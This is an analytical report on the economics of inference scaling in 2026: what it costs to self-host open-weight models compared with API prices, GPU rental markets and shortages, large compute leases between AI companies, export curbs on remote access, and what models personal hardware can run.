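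Very large installations save even more. SemiAnalysis' *GLM 5/5.1 · Performance per Dollar* compares B300 chips with a rack of 72 linked chips, running one of Z.ai's GLM models at 59 tokens a second per user. The B300s handled about 20 requests at once at $0.24 per million tokens, while the rack handled about 1,010 at $0.06, although the chips cost nearly the same per hour. The gap may be smaller than this, because some of SemiAnalysis' multi-chip results count only the chips that do one stage of the work. At twice the speed per user, the rack is only about a third more efficient. Only an operator with very many customers can fill a rack.

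### What an idle server costs

The cost of running a model alone follows from one formula:

cost per token = hourly server cost / (tokens per hour at full load × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of its full-load output that a server delivers during the hours someone pays for it. A server at 10% utilisation costs ten times as much per token as one at 100%.

Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which has 753 billion weights, is a good test case. Z.ai made it by further training GLM-5.2 without changing the architecture, so a server should run both at the same speed. Lambda, an American company that rents out AI chips, tested GLM-5.2 on a server with eight B200 chips. With 32 simultaneous requests, each with about 8,000 tokens of input and 2,000 of output, the server processed 7,270 tokens a second, or 26.2 million an hour. Lambda's *AI cloud pricing* lists the chips at $6.69 an hour each, so the server costs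 $53.52 an hour, or $2.04 per million tokens.

*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, a newsletter article, lists Z.ai's own price for GLM-5.3 as $1.40 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens. With four input tokens for every output token, that averages $2.00 per million tokens, so Lambda's server would have to run at full capacity all the time to come close to Z.ai's price.

Lambda's test may not have pushed the server to its limit. SemiAnalysis' *Running GLM-5 on B300* reports 2,988 tokens a second per chip for a model of nearly the same size, more than three times Lambda's rate. SemiAnalysis used newer chips, stored the weights at half a byte each instead of one byte, and sent eight input tokens for every output token. The table gives the cost per million tokens with those chips priced at $4.25 an hour, SemiAnalysis' latest retail figure.

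| Utilisation | Lambda's test | SemiAnalysis' test |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $2.04 | $0.40 |
| 60% | $3.41 | $0.66 |
| 2% | $102 | $20 |
| Z.ai's price for the same mix of tokens | $2.00 | $1.73 |

At 60% utilisation, a well-tuned server costs less than half of what Z.ai charges, while an untuned one costs 1.7 times Z.ai's price. At 2%, a realistic figure for one person, running the model alone costs 11 to 51 times as much as buying from Z.ai. Each of the 32 requests in Lambda's test accounted for about 3% of the load, so one user would reach 2% by keeping the model writing about two-thirds of the time.

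Patil (2026), in *Beyond Per-Token Pricing*, measured the same effect by sending requests to three smaller open models at rates from 1 to 200 a second. On the same hardware, Mixtral 8x7B cost $15.25 per million output tokens at one request a second and $0.87 at 25 a second. One request a second is 86,400 a day, so many small organisations would fall below the lowest rate in the experiment. Patil also found that most public cost calculators use only the model and the number of tokens as inputs, and so assume a full server. The chip's monitoring software does not reliably show unused capacity either, because it can show a chip as busy while it handles a single request.

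AI agents change the comparison because they repeatedly send the same long text to the model, so the server can reuse most of its earlier processing. SemiAnalysis' *Running GLM-5.3 on B300* reports 34,534 tokens a second per chip on a simulated coding job, or $0.034 per million tokens at the retail chip price. Z.ai's lowest rate, for cached input, is $0.26, so this setup would undercut it at about 13% utilisation. A small team would probably get lower throughput, since SemiAnalysis used specialised software and, in some cases, several servers.

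Anyone who rents by the hour can also raise utilisation by saving up work and switching the server off afterwards. The group's $100,000 pays for 78 days of Lambda's server, and a full year costs about $469,000. A laboratory with thousands of problems to solve can keep the server busy for those 78 days, but a company that has to answer customers whenever they write can't save up its work in this way.

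Large, steady demand makes self-hosting attractive. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026) estimates that a conversational assistant with heavy traffic would cost about $6 million a year through a closed model's API (the interface programs use to send it requests) and $200,000 on its operator's own servers. The estimate leaves out engineers' pay. It also compares a closed model's list price with the hardware cost of a much smaller open model, so part of the thirtyfold saving comes from the choice of model. The operator could also have saved that part by buying the open model from a cloud host.

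### How large the models have become

DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, has 671 billion weights, and K3 has four times as many. Tunguz, a venture capitalist, lists three models released or previewed within five days in July 2026: Inkling, from the American company Thinking Machines (975 billion weights), K3, and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 (2.4 trillion). Z.ai later released GLM-5.3 Flash, which has 320 billion weights, under the permissive MIT licence.

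Thunder Compute, which also rents out chips, puts K3 at about 1,560 gigabytes in its compressed format. Pipeshift's *How to Deploy GLM-5.2 for Low-Latency Inference* gives 465 gigabytes for a similarly compressed GLM-5.2. Both work out to roughly 0.6 bytes per weight. The next table applies that ratio to the other three models and assumes B200 chips, with 180 gigabytes each, rented at Lambda's price.

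| Model | Weights | Memory | Chips | Rent per hour | How long $100,000 lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,560 GB | 16 | $107 | 39 days |
| Qwen 3.8 | 2.4 trillion | about 1,440 GB | 16 | $107 | 39 days |
| Inkling | 975 billion | about 590 GB | 4 | $27 | 156 days |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 320 billion | about 190 GB | 2 | $13 | 311 days |

Qwen 3.8 would exactly fill an eight-chip server and leave no room for the users' text, so it needs a second server. Sixteen chips are enough to load K3 but not to run it well. Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips, which would cost $428 an hour and use up the group's budget in under ten days.

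The group can therefore run GLM-5.3 Flash for most of a year, Inkling for several months, and the two largest models only for short periods. The person's $2,000 computer has tens of gigabytes of memory, far too little for any of the four models. The same $2,000 would rent the chips for GLM-5.3 Flash for six days.

Buying hardware is less attractive for the group. *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment* (2025) put the price of six older A100 chips at $90,000. They could run a 355-gigabyte model and generate about 253 million tokens a month. A host would charge $1,115 for that many tokens at GLM-5.3's output price, so the chips would take almost seven years to pay for themselves, even with free electricity. The hardware for the trillion-weight Kimi K2 cost $240,000.

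The largest models are not always much better than those that fit on one server. Mozilla found that on 1 September 2026, the best open model that ran on one server was ten points behind the leader on Artificial Analysis's index, and the best that ran on a single chip was 23 behind. GLM-5.3, which fits on one server because it has the same number of weights as GLM-5.2, scored 60, three points behind the leader, Claude Opus 5. Once Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights, an open model that fits on one server was about as good as K3, which also scored 60 and which Moonshot recommends running on 64 chips.

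### Who serves open weights, and at what price

Developers usually sell access to their own open models. Specialist hosts such as Together AI, Fireworks and Baseten run models that others have released, and all three were serving GLM-5.3 Flash by early September 2026, when Telnyx, a competitor, compared their speeds with its own. Hyperscalers serve open models too. *What Open Technology Tells us about the Costs of AI*, a draft analysis by yjernite, reports that Google's cloud has sold DeepSeek V3.2 for $0.56 per million input tokens and $1.68 per million output tokens. BestHub reports that in China, Alibaba Cloud, Baidu Cloud and Volcano Engine sell cheap coding subscriptions that run on open models.

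Open models are not always much cheaper than closed ones. Tunguz calculated that in July 2026 the median leading open model was only about 15% cheaper per token than OpenAI's GPT-5.2, though the cheapest, DeepSeek V4 Flash, was about 90% cheaper. Costs per task are also mixed. On Artificial Analysis's index, GLM-5.3 cost $0.68 per task and Claude Opus 5 cost $2.34, but the closed Grok 4.6 scored 61 for $0.84, the same price as K3.

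Chips account for a small part of the listed prices. SemiAnalysis estimates that a B300 chip costs its owner about $2.26 an hour, which comes to $0.21 per million tokens for GLM-5 at full load and $0.35 at 60% utilisation. Z.ai charges $1.73 for the same mix of tokens, about five times the cost at 60% utilisation. For K3, SemiAnalysis' *Agentic Inference Costs* gives $0.038 to $0.114 per million tokens on Nvidia's chips, while the lowest rate on Moonshot's price list, for cached input, is $0.30. The difference between chip cost and listed price is an upper limit on the profit margin, because it also has to cover staff, training, free users and discounts.

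*Learning the Cost of Reliable Inference* (2026) studied providers' margins using an auction. Providers bid to answer a type of query, the cheapest one that meets a quality standard wins, and the user pays the second-lowest bid. The winner's margin ranged from 10% to 71%, depending on the task and the standard. The margin equals the gap between the two lowest costs, so competition pushes prices close to cost only when the two cheapest providers are about equally efficient.

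Estimates of how widely open models are used vary greatly depending on whose use is measured. Mozilla reports that eight of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many hosts, had open weights in August 2026, and seven of those eight were Chinese. But OpenRouter's users are choosing between models, while most large companies buy directly from a developer or a cloud provider. The World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026) cites an estimate by the investment firm Menlo Ventures that three providers account for about 88% of American companies' API use. The article's author works for Reflection, which develops open models and has an interest in stressing that concentration.

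An economist at the expenses company Ramp says business spending on open models is growing at a "marginal but meaningful" rate and jumps whenever a new Chinese model attracts attention (Kulp 2026, *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches*). Mozilla's survey of developers suggests why spending trails interest. More of them use open models (79%) than closed ones (71%), but open models reach production less often, by 12 percentage points. The difficulty developers named most often was the cost of infrastructure and compute, though only 27% did so.

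### When the developers ran short of chips

A developer can release excellent weights and still be unable to serve everyone who wants to use the model. After Moonshot launched Kimi K2.5 in early 2026, it tightened its per-minute token limits for API customers. Some companies offered to commit to spending tens of millions of dollars to get priority, according to CnTechPost's *Kimi maker Moonshot's annual recurring revenue tops $100 million after K2.5 launch* (2026).

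K3 ran into the same problem on a larger scale. Moonshot opened it to users on 16 July and stopped taking new consumer subscriptions three days later. The company said demand over 48 hours had far exceeded its forecasts and was close to the limit of its capacity (Liu and Zhang, 2026, *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 suspends new subscriptions*). It reserved its chips for existing subscribers and planned to admit new ones gradually as it added more chips. *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* (Shen, 2026) links the pause to China's difficulty in getting AI chips. American export controls bar Chinese developers from the most advanced ones, and Moonshot's president, Yutong Zhang, told the World Economic Forum that the company could not simply scale up its compute (Fortune, 2026).

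Moonshot released K3's weights on 27 July, eight days after the pause, and Willison found seven providers offering the model on OpenRouter the same day. Open weights thus let other companies use their chips to make up for the developer's shortage within days, which users of a closed model can't count on.

DeepSeek raised its prices on 16 August, increasing the price of output tokens 2.3- to 4.6-fold. Mozilla calls this the first rise in an open model's list price. Two weeks earlier, DeepSeek had overtaken Google as the company with the most requests on OpenRouter, so a chip shortage is a plausible cause, but Mozilla doesn't give a reason for the increase.

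Closed developers have run short of computing capacity too. Alderson, who writes about the economics of AI, notes that Anthropic warned capacity might be tight when it extended a temporary increase in its weekly usage limits, and that it rents 300 megawatts of computing capacity from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month. OpenAI, by contrast, had capacity to spare and cut the price of its cheapest model by 80%. Chinese developers are at a disadvantage because they can't buy more capacity as easily when they run short.

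### Who keeps the saving

If hosts can serve a free model for a fraction of what they charge, they may keep the difference, or competition may make them pass it on to users. Both happen, and the model's licence and the supply of chips affect the balance.

Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, found that token prices fell about 600-fold between 2020 and 2026, and that competition replaced better technology as the main cause in May 2024, the month DeepSeek released its V2 model. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) argues that V2 lowered the price buyers expected to pay, and that open weights restrain sellers' prices even when few customers switch, because every customer could. However, Du found no clear downward trend in the prices of flagship models, which matter most for inference scaling. Among these, reasoning models cost on average 31.5 times as much as others.

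K3's licence weakens this competition. A company with more than $20 million in yearly revenue needs a separate agreement with Moonshot AI before it can sell access to the model. Moonshot has asked Microsoft, Amazon and Google for up to 30% of what they would earn from K3, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot AI wants 30% of what US clouds earn from Kimi K3*. The talks were at an early stage, and Outlook Business lists the revenue split, data access and the auditing of token counts as unresolved. A host that gives up 30% of its revenue has to charge 1.43 times its other costs to break even.

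Most of the providers Willison found on OpenRouter charged the same as Moonshot. A commenter on Moonshot AI's page for the model blamed the licence, since hosts need the company's permission and have little reason to undercut it. Chip shortages could also explain the matching prices, because a host that can already sell all its capacity gains nothing by charging less. MIT-licensed models such as GLM-5.3 Flash are a better test of competition, since any host may sell them at any price.

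Alderson thinks pricing power has passed to whoever has spare hardware. Many companies reserved chips for two or three years at about $2 an hour, and the investor Gavin Baker expects them to pay around $4 when those contracts end. Chip owners would keep that increase, whichever model runs on the chips. This supports a modest version of the claim that inference scaling favours compute holders, since even users of free models pay for compute.

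For the group, though, a host's margin matters less than the cost of running the model alone. At $2.00 per million tokens, $100,000 buys 50 billion tokens of GLM-5.3 from Z.ai, enough for 5,000 runs at 10 million tokens each, the largest budget AISI used on most of its benchmarks. On Lambda's server, the same money would buy 29 billion tokens at 60% utilisation or about 1 billion at 2%.

The large operator has 10,000 times the group's budget and pays about $0.35 per million tokens on its own chips, while the group pays Z.ai $1.73. The operator can therefore generate roughly 50,000 times as many tokens.

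K3's licence lets the group run the model internally. If it pays a host instead, the host can see its requests, refuse its business or raise prices. Someone with stolen weights can hardly give them to a public host, so they have to pay the cost of running the model alone.

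## Checking whether the missing compute can be rented

A weight holder doesn't need to own chips to run a model, because many companies rent them out by the hour. For a single job, it can pay rent for that job instead of buying a data centre. If enough chips are free when the weight holder needs them, and their owner will rent to that customer, the compute holder's advantage would be no more than a bigger budget.

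### What $100,000 rents

Rental prices vary widely even for the same chip. *H100 Rental Price in September 2026* (Narahari, 2026) lists Nvidia's H100, an older model, at about $2 to $12 an hour, and slightly less for interruptible capacity, which the owner can take back at any time. Narahari writes for Akash, which sells such rentals. *H100 Rental Measures Diverge* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that in mid-October an index of actual transactions stood at $2.74, while the median advertised price was $3.53.

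Newer chips cost much more to rent. Ornn, which tracks what renters actually pay, put the H200 at $6.53 in late November, and Nvidia's Blackwell-generation B200 and B300 at $9.07 and $10.87, according to the Chinese news agency Cailianshe (2026). The table also includes prices for the blocks of H100 time that Amazon sells in advance, taken from IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared*.

| Chip | Price per hour | Chip-hours for $100,000 | Days on an eight-chip server |
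|---|---|---|---|
| H100, transactions | $2.74 | 36,500 | 190 |
| H100, Amazon's prepaid blocks | $5.97 | 16,750 | 87 |
| H200, transactions | $6.53 | 15,300 | 80 |
| B200, transactions | $9.07 | 11,000 | 57 |
| B300, transactions | $10.87 | 9,200 | 48 |

At Ornn's rent of $10.87 an hour, SemiAnalysis' well-tuned B300 server costs $1.68 per million tokens at 60% utilisation. Z.ai charges $1.73, so renting a server saves very little compared with paying a host.

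The group can still do a lot with a rented server. At Ornn's price and 60% utilisation, running Lambda's eight-chip B200 server costs $4.62 per million tokens. In AISI's FrontierMath tests, going from 1 million to 10 million tokens per run added 11.7 points. On the rented server, that increase would raise the cost of a run from about $5 to $46, so $100,000 would pay for about 2,160 of the longer runs. If the next tenfold increase also added 11.7 points, a 100-million-token run would cost $462, and the group could afford 216 of them. These estimates assume that an open model's score would rise at the same rate without flattening, but AISI tested closed models and stopped at 10 million tokens on that benchmark.

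With $2,000, the person can rent the same server for 27 hours. That is enough time for 43 of the 10-million-token runs if they save up enough work to keep the server at 60% utilisation.

*The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* (Ornn Data, 2026) puts the cost of running open models on rented chips far lower, at $0.12 to $0.35 per million output tokens. At those rates the group could buy between 290 and 830 billion output tokens. The estimate assumes full utilisation, which few renters of the group's size would reach.

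The group could not afford to rent enough compute for a very large job. Suppose an open model were as good as the one OpenAI used on the Navier–Stokes problem, and 10,000 agents each generated 50 tokens a second for 88 hours, or about 158 billion tokens in total. Lambda's server generates about 5.2 million output tokens an hour while reading four times as many, so the job would take roughly 30,000 server-hours and cost about $2.2 million at Ornn's B200 price, even with no idle time. The group could pay for less than 5% of that. The job would take three and a half years on a single server, and finishing it in 88 hours would take about 2,750 chips at once.

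### Prices and shortages in 2026

A price list is of little use when no chips are available. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* describes such a period in early 2026. The price of a one-year H100 contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, and every type of chip rented by the hour without a long contract sold out. Customers who were already renting these chips kept them despite price rises, because they feared they would not get them back. A group that needed a server then might have found none at any listed price.

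Prices kept rising into the autumn. Nebius, a cloud company, raised its hourly rates for four Nvidia chips by 17% to 21% from 1 October (Scott 2026, *Nebius Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%*). But by late November Ornn's index had fallen 24% from its October peak for the B300, 16% from its November peak for the H200 and 9% for the B200. SpaceX, which also rents out data centres, cut its price for small clusters of Blackwell chips from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12, roughly what its largest customers paid. This removed most of the premium that small customers had been paying because chips were scarce. On 30 November The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden excess of supply.

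According to EconoTimes' *Musk Says Large, High-Speed GPU Cluster Rents Rise* (7 December 2026), Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, said that rental prices were falling for clusters of fewer than 5,000 chips without high-speed networking but rising sharply for large clusters with it. The investor Gavin Baker said that companies looking for at least 1,024 chips could not find enough even when they offered more than November's prices. Musk rents out chips and Baker was an early investor in Nvidia, so both gain if buyers expect a shortage.

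If they are right, the split helps weight holders, because separate attempts or agents don't need fast links between servers. The agents would exchange only text. Even the 2,750-chip job could run on 344 servers without such links, the kind of capacity that was getting cheaper.

Chips rented on interruptible terms also suit this work. If the owner takes a server back, the renter loses only the attempts in progress, and saving the program's notes regularly reduces that loss.

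### AI companies that rent from each other

Some leading developers also rent compute. The best-documented case is Anthropic's lease from SpaceX, because both companies have described it in documents for investors.

Anthropic announced in May 2026 that it would use all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre, with more than 300 megawatts and over 220,000 Nvidia chips, but did not disclose the price. SpaceX's prospectus put it at $1.25 billion a month through May 2029. An Anthropic spokesperson confirmed the monthly figure, according to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*. That comes to about $45 billion over three years, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reported.

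The $1.25 billion covers more chips than the 220,000 in the first announcement, though commentators such as Alderson have paired it with that announcement's 300 megawatts. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the two companies' filings and finds that the price covers about 325,000 chips in two data centres. This works out to roughly $5.27 per chip-hour, whereas dividing by 220,000 would give $7.78.

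The deal had grown by October, when Anthropic's prospectus put its spending with SpaceX at up to $120.5 billion over terms that run into 2029, or about $3.1 billion a month after full delivery in December. SpaceX has not named Anthropic in its filings since June, but its third-quarter report shows an unnamed customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, paying about $1.68 billion a month. Cape Fear Advisors point out that one would expect a figure between the June and October rates while SpaceX was still delivering capacity.

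SpaceX also rents compute to Google, which pays $920 million a month under an agreement that runs to June 2029, according to the Chinese news site ifeng (2026). Reflection AI, the American developer of open models, agreed to pay SpaceX $150 million a month through 2029, according to *SpaceX Reflection AI deal* (Constantin, 2026). Reflection's payments come to $1.8 billion a year, almost twice the large operator's whole budget.

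A developer without data centres can therefore rent compute on the scale of the leaders if investors will pay for it. Anthropic rents most of its compute from companies that sell competing models. *Anthropic’s $750 Billion Compute Bill* (Parekh, 2026) cites a draft of the company's prospectus for a total that could reach $750 billion, including $111 billion with Google, $110 billion with Amazon and $31 billion with Microsoft. The published prospectus gives a lower total of $542 billion to $567 billion (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*).

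### When owners stop renting

An owner has good reason to stop renting out chips when its own use of them is worth more. Constantin (2026) reports in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* that SpaceX leased out the site after running into delays and mismatched chips when it tried to link it to its other data centres. The capacity was therefore worth less to SpaceX than to a tenant. Even so, SpaceX asked for a short lease because, Musk said, "we might need the compute back at some point" (Stocktwits, *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term*).

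By November the incentive had reversed. *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that rentals to the two companies now bring in more than half of SpaceX's revenue, and that Musk warned engineers they could lose their jobs for wasting chips. The filings make that share plausible, since Anthropic's payments were 34.5% of third-quarter revenue and three full months of payments from Google would add about 19%.

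Long contracts take capacity off the market even when the owner is keen to rent. Once a customer has reserved a data centre for three years, nobody else can use it unless the customer gives it up. Large buyers also pay more for short-term compute. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Amended* (2026), Anthropic buys it when demand exceeds its long-term capacity, and an amended filing put this spending at $5.0 billion in one quarter.

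Compute owners may also refuse to supply a competitor. Anthropic warned investors that its cloud suppliers could "prioritize their own compute needs" and learn about its plans from its orders. So far, Google, Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX have rented to Anthropic despite competing with it, and the first three have also invested in it, so they profit from its growth. But either side can end the two SpaceX agreements on 90 days' notice, which can be given from January 2027 for one agreement and March 2027 for the other. SpaceX could therefore take back the chips under the first by early April and those under the second by the end of May.

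Anthropic executives told analysts in November that the lease would not continue past the middle of 2027. Musk replied that Anthropic had told him it would very probably stay and wanted far more compute. SemiAnalysis reported that Anthropic would give up a cluster of about 50,000 H200s, which SpaceX was already offering to others for early 2027 at around $5 per GPU-hour. That offer fits the executives' account better than Musk's, at least for those chips.

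To depend less on its competitors, Anthropic has started leasing data centres through partners, at a cost of $125.2 billion over five years. The group doesn't face this problem because it rents only a few servers for a few weeks. Any of several dozen companies can supply them, and none has a reason to see the group as a rival.

### Customer checks and remote access

A company that rents out servers usually knows less about what its customers do than a company that sells a model's answers does. The renter installs the software and the weights, and the owner sees payment details, hours and how hard the chips are working. Terms of use can forbid crime or work on weapons, but fully enforcing them would require inspecting customers' machines, which businesses with confidential data would not accept. Checking who the customers are is more practical.

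Identity checks work only if nearly every seller makes them. The advertised H100 prices from October came from 34 providers, so a customer turned away by one can try the other 33. Determined customers can also lie about who they are. Anthropic found 24,000 fraudulent accounts on its own service.

The US Commerce Department proposed in January 2024 that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report those who train large AI models. The reporting requirement would miss most inference scaling, because someone who rents eight chips to run a finished model isn't training one, and a single server doesn't stand out among a cloud company's thousands.

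Remote access matters more for states and large foreign companies. A Chinese company that rents chips abroad doesn't import them, so export controls don't stop it. By late November 2026, restrictions on Chinese AI companies had extended to remote use of Nvidia chips in data centres across Southeast Asia, according to Parekh's *SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine* (2026). Parekh expects this to free more chips for American developers in the short term.

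Such curbs can leave a model's developer less able to run it than others are. An American company with the weights of Moonshot's K3 can run the model on rented chips that Moonshot is not allowed to rent, subject to K3's licence.

### Models that stay inside the company

Rented chips are useful only to someone with weights to run on them. When OpenAI's unreleased model disproved Erdős's conjecture, outsiders could not buy its answers or run it. Renting chips does not shorten the lag between open-weight and closed models, which is longer for closed models that are unreleased.

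A developer can also sell a model only to customers it approves. A company it refuses has less capability than an approved company with the same budget, and cannot make up the difference by renting more chips. Anthropic already excludes China from its market. A refused customer can try to buy access through a reseller, but one who needs the model for months of work risks losing access partway through.

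Developers lose revenue when they hold a model back. Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on compute in the second quarter of 2026 and took in $11.6 billion in revenue, so it needs to sell its models to pay for the chips it has ordered. This makes a long delay unlikely for a model that many customers would buy. Developers have less reason to release a model so expensive to run that few customers would pay for it, or one whose answers are worth more to them than the fees. Inference scaling gives compute holders the largest lead in these cases.

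### Which actors can rent what they lack

The table gives the cost of four jobs at November's rental prices. The first two figures assume 60% utilisation, the third assumes full load, and the fourth is the yearly cost of Reflection's lease.

| Job | Rent | Who can pay |
|---|---|---|
| One run of 10 million tokens | $46 | all three actors |
| 1,000 such runs | $46,000 | the group and the large operator |
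| 10,000 agents for 88 hours | $2.2 million | the large operator |
| Reflection's lease for a year | $1.8 billion | none of the three |

For jobs of up to a few billion tokens, renting removes most of the disadvantage of a group that has good weights, some technical skill and a few weeks to spare. The group's remaining handicap is that open models lag behind closed ones. A compute shortage like the one in early 2026 could delay the group by weeks or months, but prepaying for a block of chips reduces that risk.

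The person can rent too, though only for a few dozen long runs, and does better with a host for small requests.

For million-dollar jobs, having the money matters more than owning the chips. A company that can raise $2.2 million can probably find 344 separate servers to rent in a market like December's, but it could not have counted on that in March. The 88-hour deadline makes this harder because it requires 2,750 chips at once. If the job could take a month, about 340 chips would be enough.

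Renting is least secure for a company that serves millions of customers. Such a company needs tens of thousands of chips for years, has to sign long contracts to get them, and may depend on a rival that can end the deal with 90 days' notice. Anthropic has accepted that risk and is paying to reduce it. Chinese developers cannot count even on that arrangement, because curbs on remote access apply to them no matter how much they are willing to pay.

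## Checking what cheaper local hardware can run

Someone who runs a model on a personal computer doesn't need a host or a rented server, so no provider can refuse them service, raise the price or read their requests. After buying the machine, they pay only for electricity. But the model has to be small enough to fit in the machine's memory, and a single machine generates text slowly.

### What limits a personal machine

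Memory determines which models fit. It has to hold the weights, some software overhead and the KV cache, a store of intermediate results that saves the model from reprocessing the whole text for every new token. The cache grows as the text gets longer.

Quantisation shrinks the weights but makes the model somewhat worse. At four bits (half a byte) each, 27 billion weights take about 15 gigabytes. Four bits can represent only 16 different values, so the compressed weights are less precise than the originals. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026), an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, puts the typical loss at 1 to 3 points on Artificial Analysis's index.

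Heavier compression reduces quality more. One version of DeepSeek V4 Flash stores most of its 284 billion weights at about two bits each and the most sensitive ones at eight. At 80.8 gigabytes, it fits on a laptop with 128 gigabytes of memory. The model's index score of 47 comes from the uncompressed version, so the compressed version is somewhat worse than that score suggests.

Once a model fits, its speed depends on memory bandwidth, the rate at which the processor reads from memory. It reads all the active weights for every token, so

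tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth / size of the active weights

Apple's M5 Max laptop chip, on sale since March 2026, can read 614 gigabytes a second from memory. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B has 27 billion weights, which take about 15 gigabytes at four bits each. All the weights are active, so the chip has to read all 15 gigabytes for each token, which limits it to about 41 tokens a second (614 / 15). At that speed, writing 5 million tokens, the smallest budget per run in AISI's experiment, takes 34 hours.

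The next table repeats the calculation for three other models. It uses 0.54 bytes per weight for the two that activate only a few of their weights for each token. The reported speeds come from the laptop article.

| Model and chip | Read per token | Ceiling (tokens per second) | Reported speed | 5 million tokens at the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion weights, all active, M4 Max | 40 GB | 14 | 8 to 12 | 102 hours |
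| gpt-oss-120b, M4 Max | 2.8 GB | 198 | 40 to 60 | 7 hours |
| Qwen3.8-27B, M5 Max | 15 GB | 41 | – | 34 hours |
| Qwen4-35B-A3B, M5 Max | 2.1 GB | 299 | – | 5 hours |

The ceiling is a fair guide for models that use all their weights for every token. The mixture-of-experts model gpt-oss-120b reaches only 20% to 30% of it, probably because it has so little to read that other work takes up most of the time. If Qwen4-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that Alibaba released on 4 December 2026, reaches the same share, it would need 15 to 23 hours for the 5 million tokens.

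These chips also slow by 30% to 50% once the text passes about 10,000 tokens, which would stretch Qwen3.8-27B's 34 hours to between two and three days. But most of an agent's tokens are usually input, which a processor handles faster because it can process many at once. If only a fifth of the 5 million tokens are output, writing them takes about 7 hours at the ceiling speed, plus the time to read the input.

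A data centre can run the attempts side by side. On one Nvidia H200 chip, Qwen4-35B-A3B writes about 330 tokens a second for a single request and 2,660 in total for 64 simultaneous requests, according to oaoage's *Qwen4-35B-A3B* (2026), a Japanese news report. A laptop can also run several attempts at once, but each needs its own KV cache, and the laptop has little spare memory for that.

Energy matters less. In *Energy Efficiency of Locally Deployed LLMs*, Zähl, Dalipaj and colleagues (2026) ran 18 open models with up to 7 billion weights on a mid-range graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory. Each model answered 15 prompts three times while software recorded the card's power use. Qwen2.5 7B wrote 57.5 tokens a second and used 2.48 joules per token. At those rates, five million tokens would take about 24 hours and 3.4 kilowatt-hours, or about 60 cents at 17 cents per kilowatt-hour, not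 counting electricity used by the rest of the computer.

Zähl and colleagues also measured inference scaling on a small model, with 4 billion weights. Switching on reasoning raised its energy use from 879 to 3,590 joules per prompt and the average time per answer from about 8 seconds to 29. Energy per token rose by only 4%, so nearly all the extra energy went into generating more tokens. For a home user, the main drawback of longer reasoning is the wait.

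### How far a gaming card trails the frontier

In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated how long frontier performance takes to become available on a single gaming card. The best such card at the time, Nvidia's RTX 5090, has 32 gigabytes of memory and cost just under $2,500, more than the person's whole $2,000 budget.

Epoch AI first worked out the largest model that would fit in each graphics card's memory, assuming four-bit weights, about 2 gigabytes of overhead and a 6.6-gigabyte KV cache for a text of 8,000 tokens. The limit was about 40 billion weights for the RTX 5090 and 28 billion for its predecessor, the RTX 4090. Epoch AI then fitted one trend line to the best open models within these limits and another to the best models of any kind, and measured the average distance between the lines.

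| Measure | Average lag |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis's index | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 7.3 months |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena (people's preferences between answers) | 12.4 months |

In *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025), Epoch AI drew the policy conclusion that any frontier capability would probably be widely available without restrictions in less than a year. The evidence is narrower than that, because all four measures reward short answers. Epoch AI itself also warned that developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks, so the lag in everyday use may be longer.

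Reasoning also leaves less memory for the weights. Epoch AI noted that current reasoning models can average 20,000 tokens of output, which raises the KV cache to about 15 gigabytes. By the same arithmetic, the largest model that fits on an RTX 5090 then has about 25 billion weights instead of 40 billion. Compressing the cache recovers some of the difference.

Epoch AI's list of open-model research ran to the end of October 2026 without an update to the estimate. Other evidence from 2026 shows fast progress on fixed hardware. Between May 2024 and May 2026, the best open model that a top MacBook Pro could run rose from 10 to 47 on Artificial Analysis's index, while the laptop's maximum memory stayed at 128 gigabytes. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* calls this a doubling of intelligence every 10.7 months, but index points don't measure amounts of intelligence, so its comparison with Moore's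 law means little. More usefully, it reports that a 27-billion-weight model scored 46 and needs only 15 gigabytes, so a gaming card could run a model almost as good as the best one for the expensive laptop.

Artificial Analysis seems to have made the index harder since then, because Qwen3.8-27B, a successor of that model, now scores 20. Qwen4-35B-A3B scored 25, according to 智东西's *35B！阿里Qwen4开源首发* (2026), a Chinese news report. This was the best result of any model with fewer than 150 billion weights, and 3 points below GPT-6 Luna, one of OpenAI's cheap closed models. Claude Opus 5.5 had scored 58 in October, 33 points above Qwen4-35B-A3B. That gap doesn't translate directly into months, but it makes it hard to believe that home computers have nearly caught up.

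According to the report, Qwen4-35B-A3B runs in 18 gigabytes of memory, which would put it within the person's reach. But the model's page from Qwen, Alibaba's model team, lists 57 billion weights in all. At four bits those would take about 31 gigabytes, so the 18-gigabyte figure probably covers only the main 35 billion.

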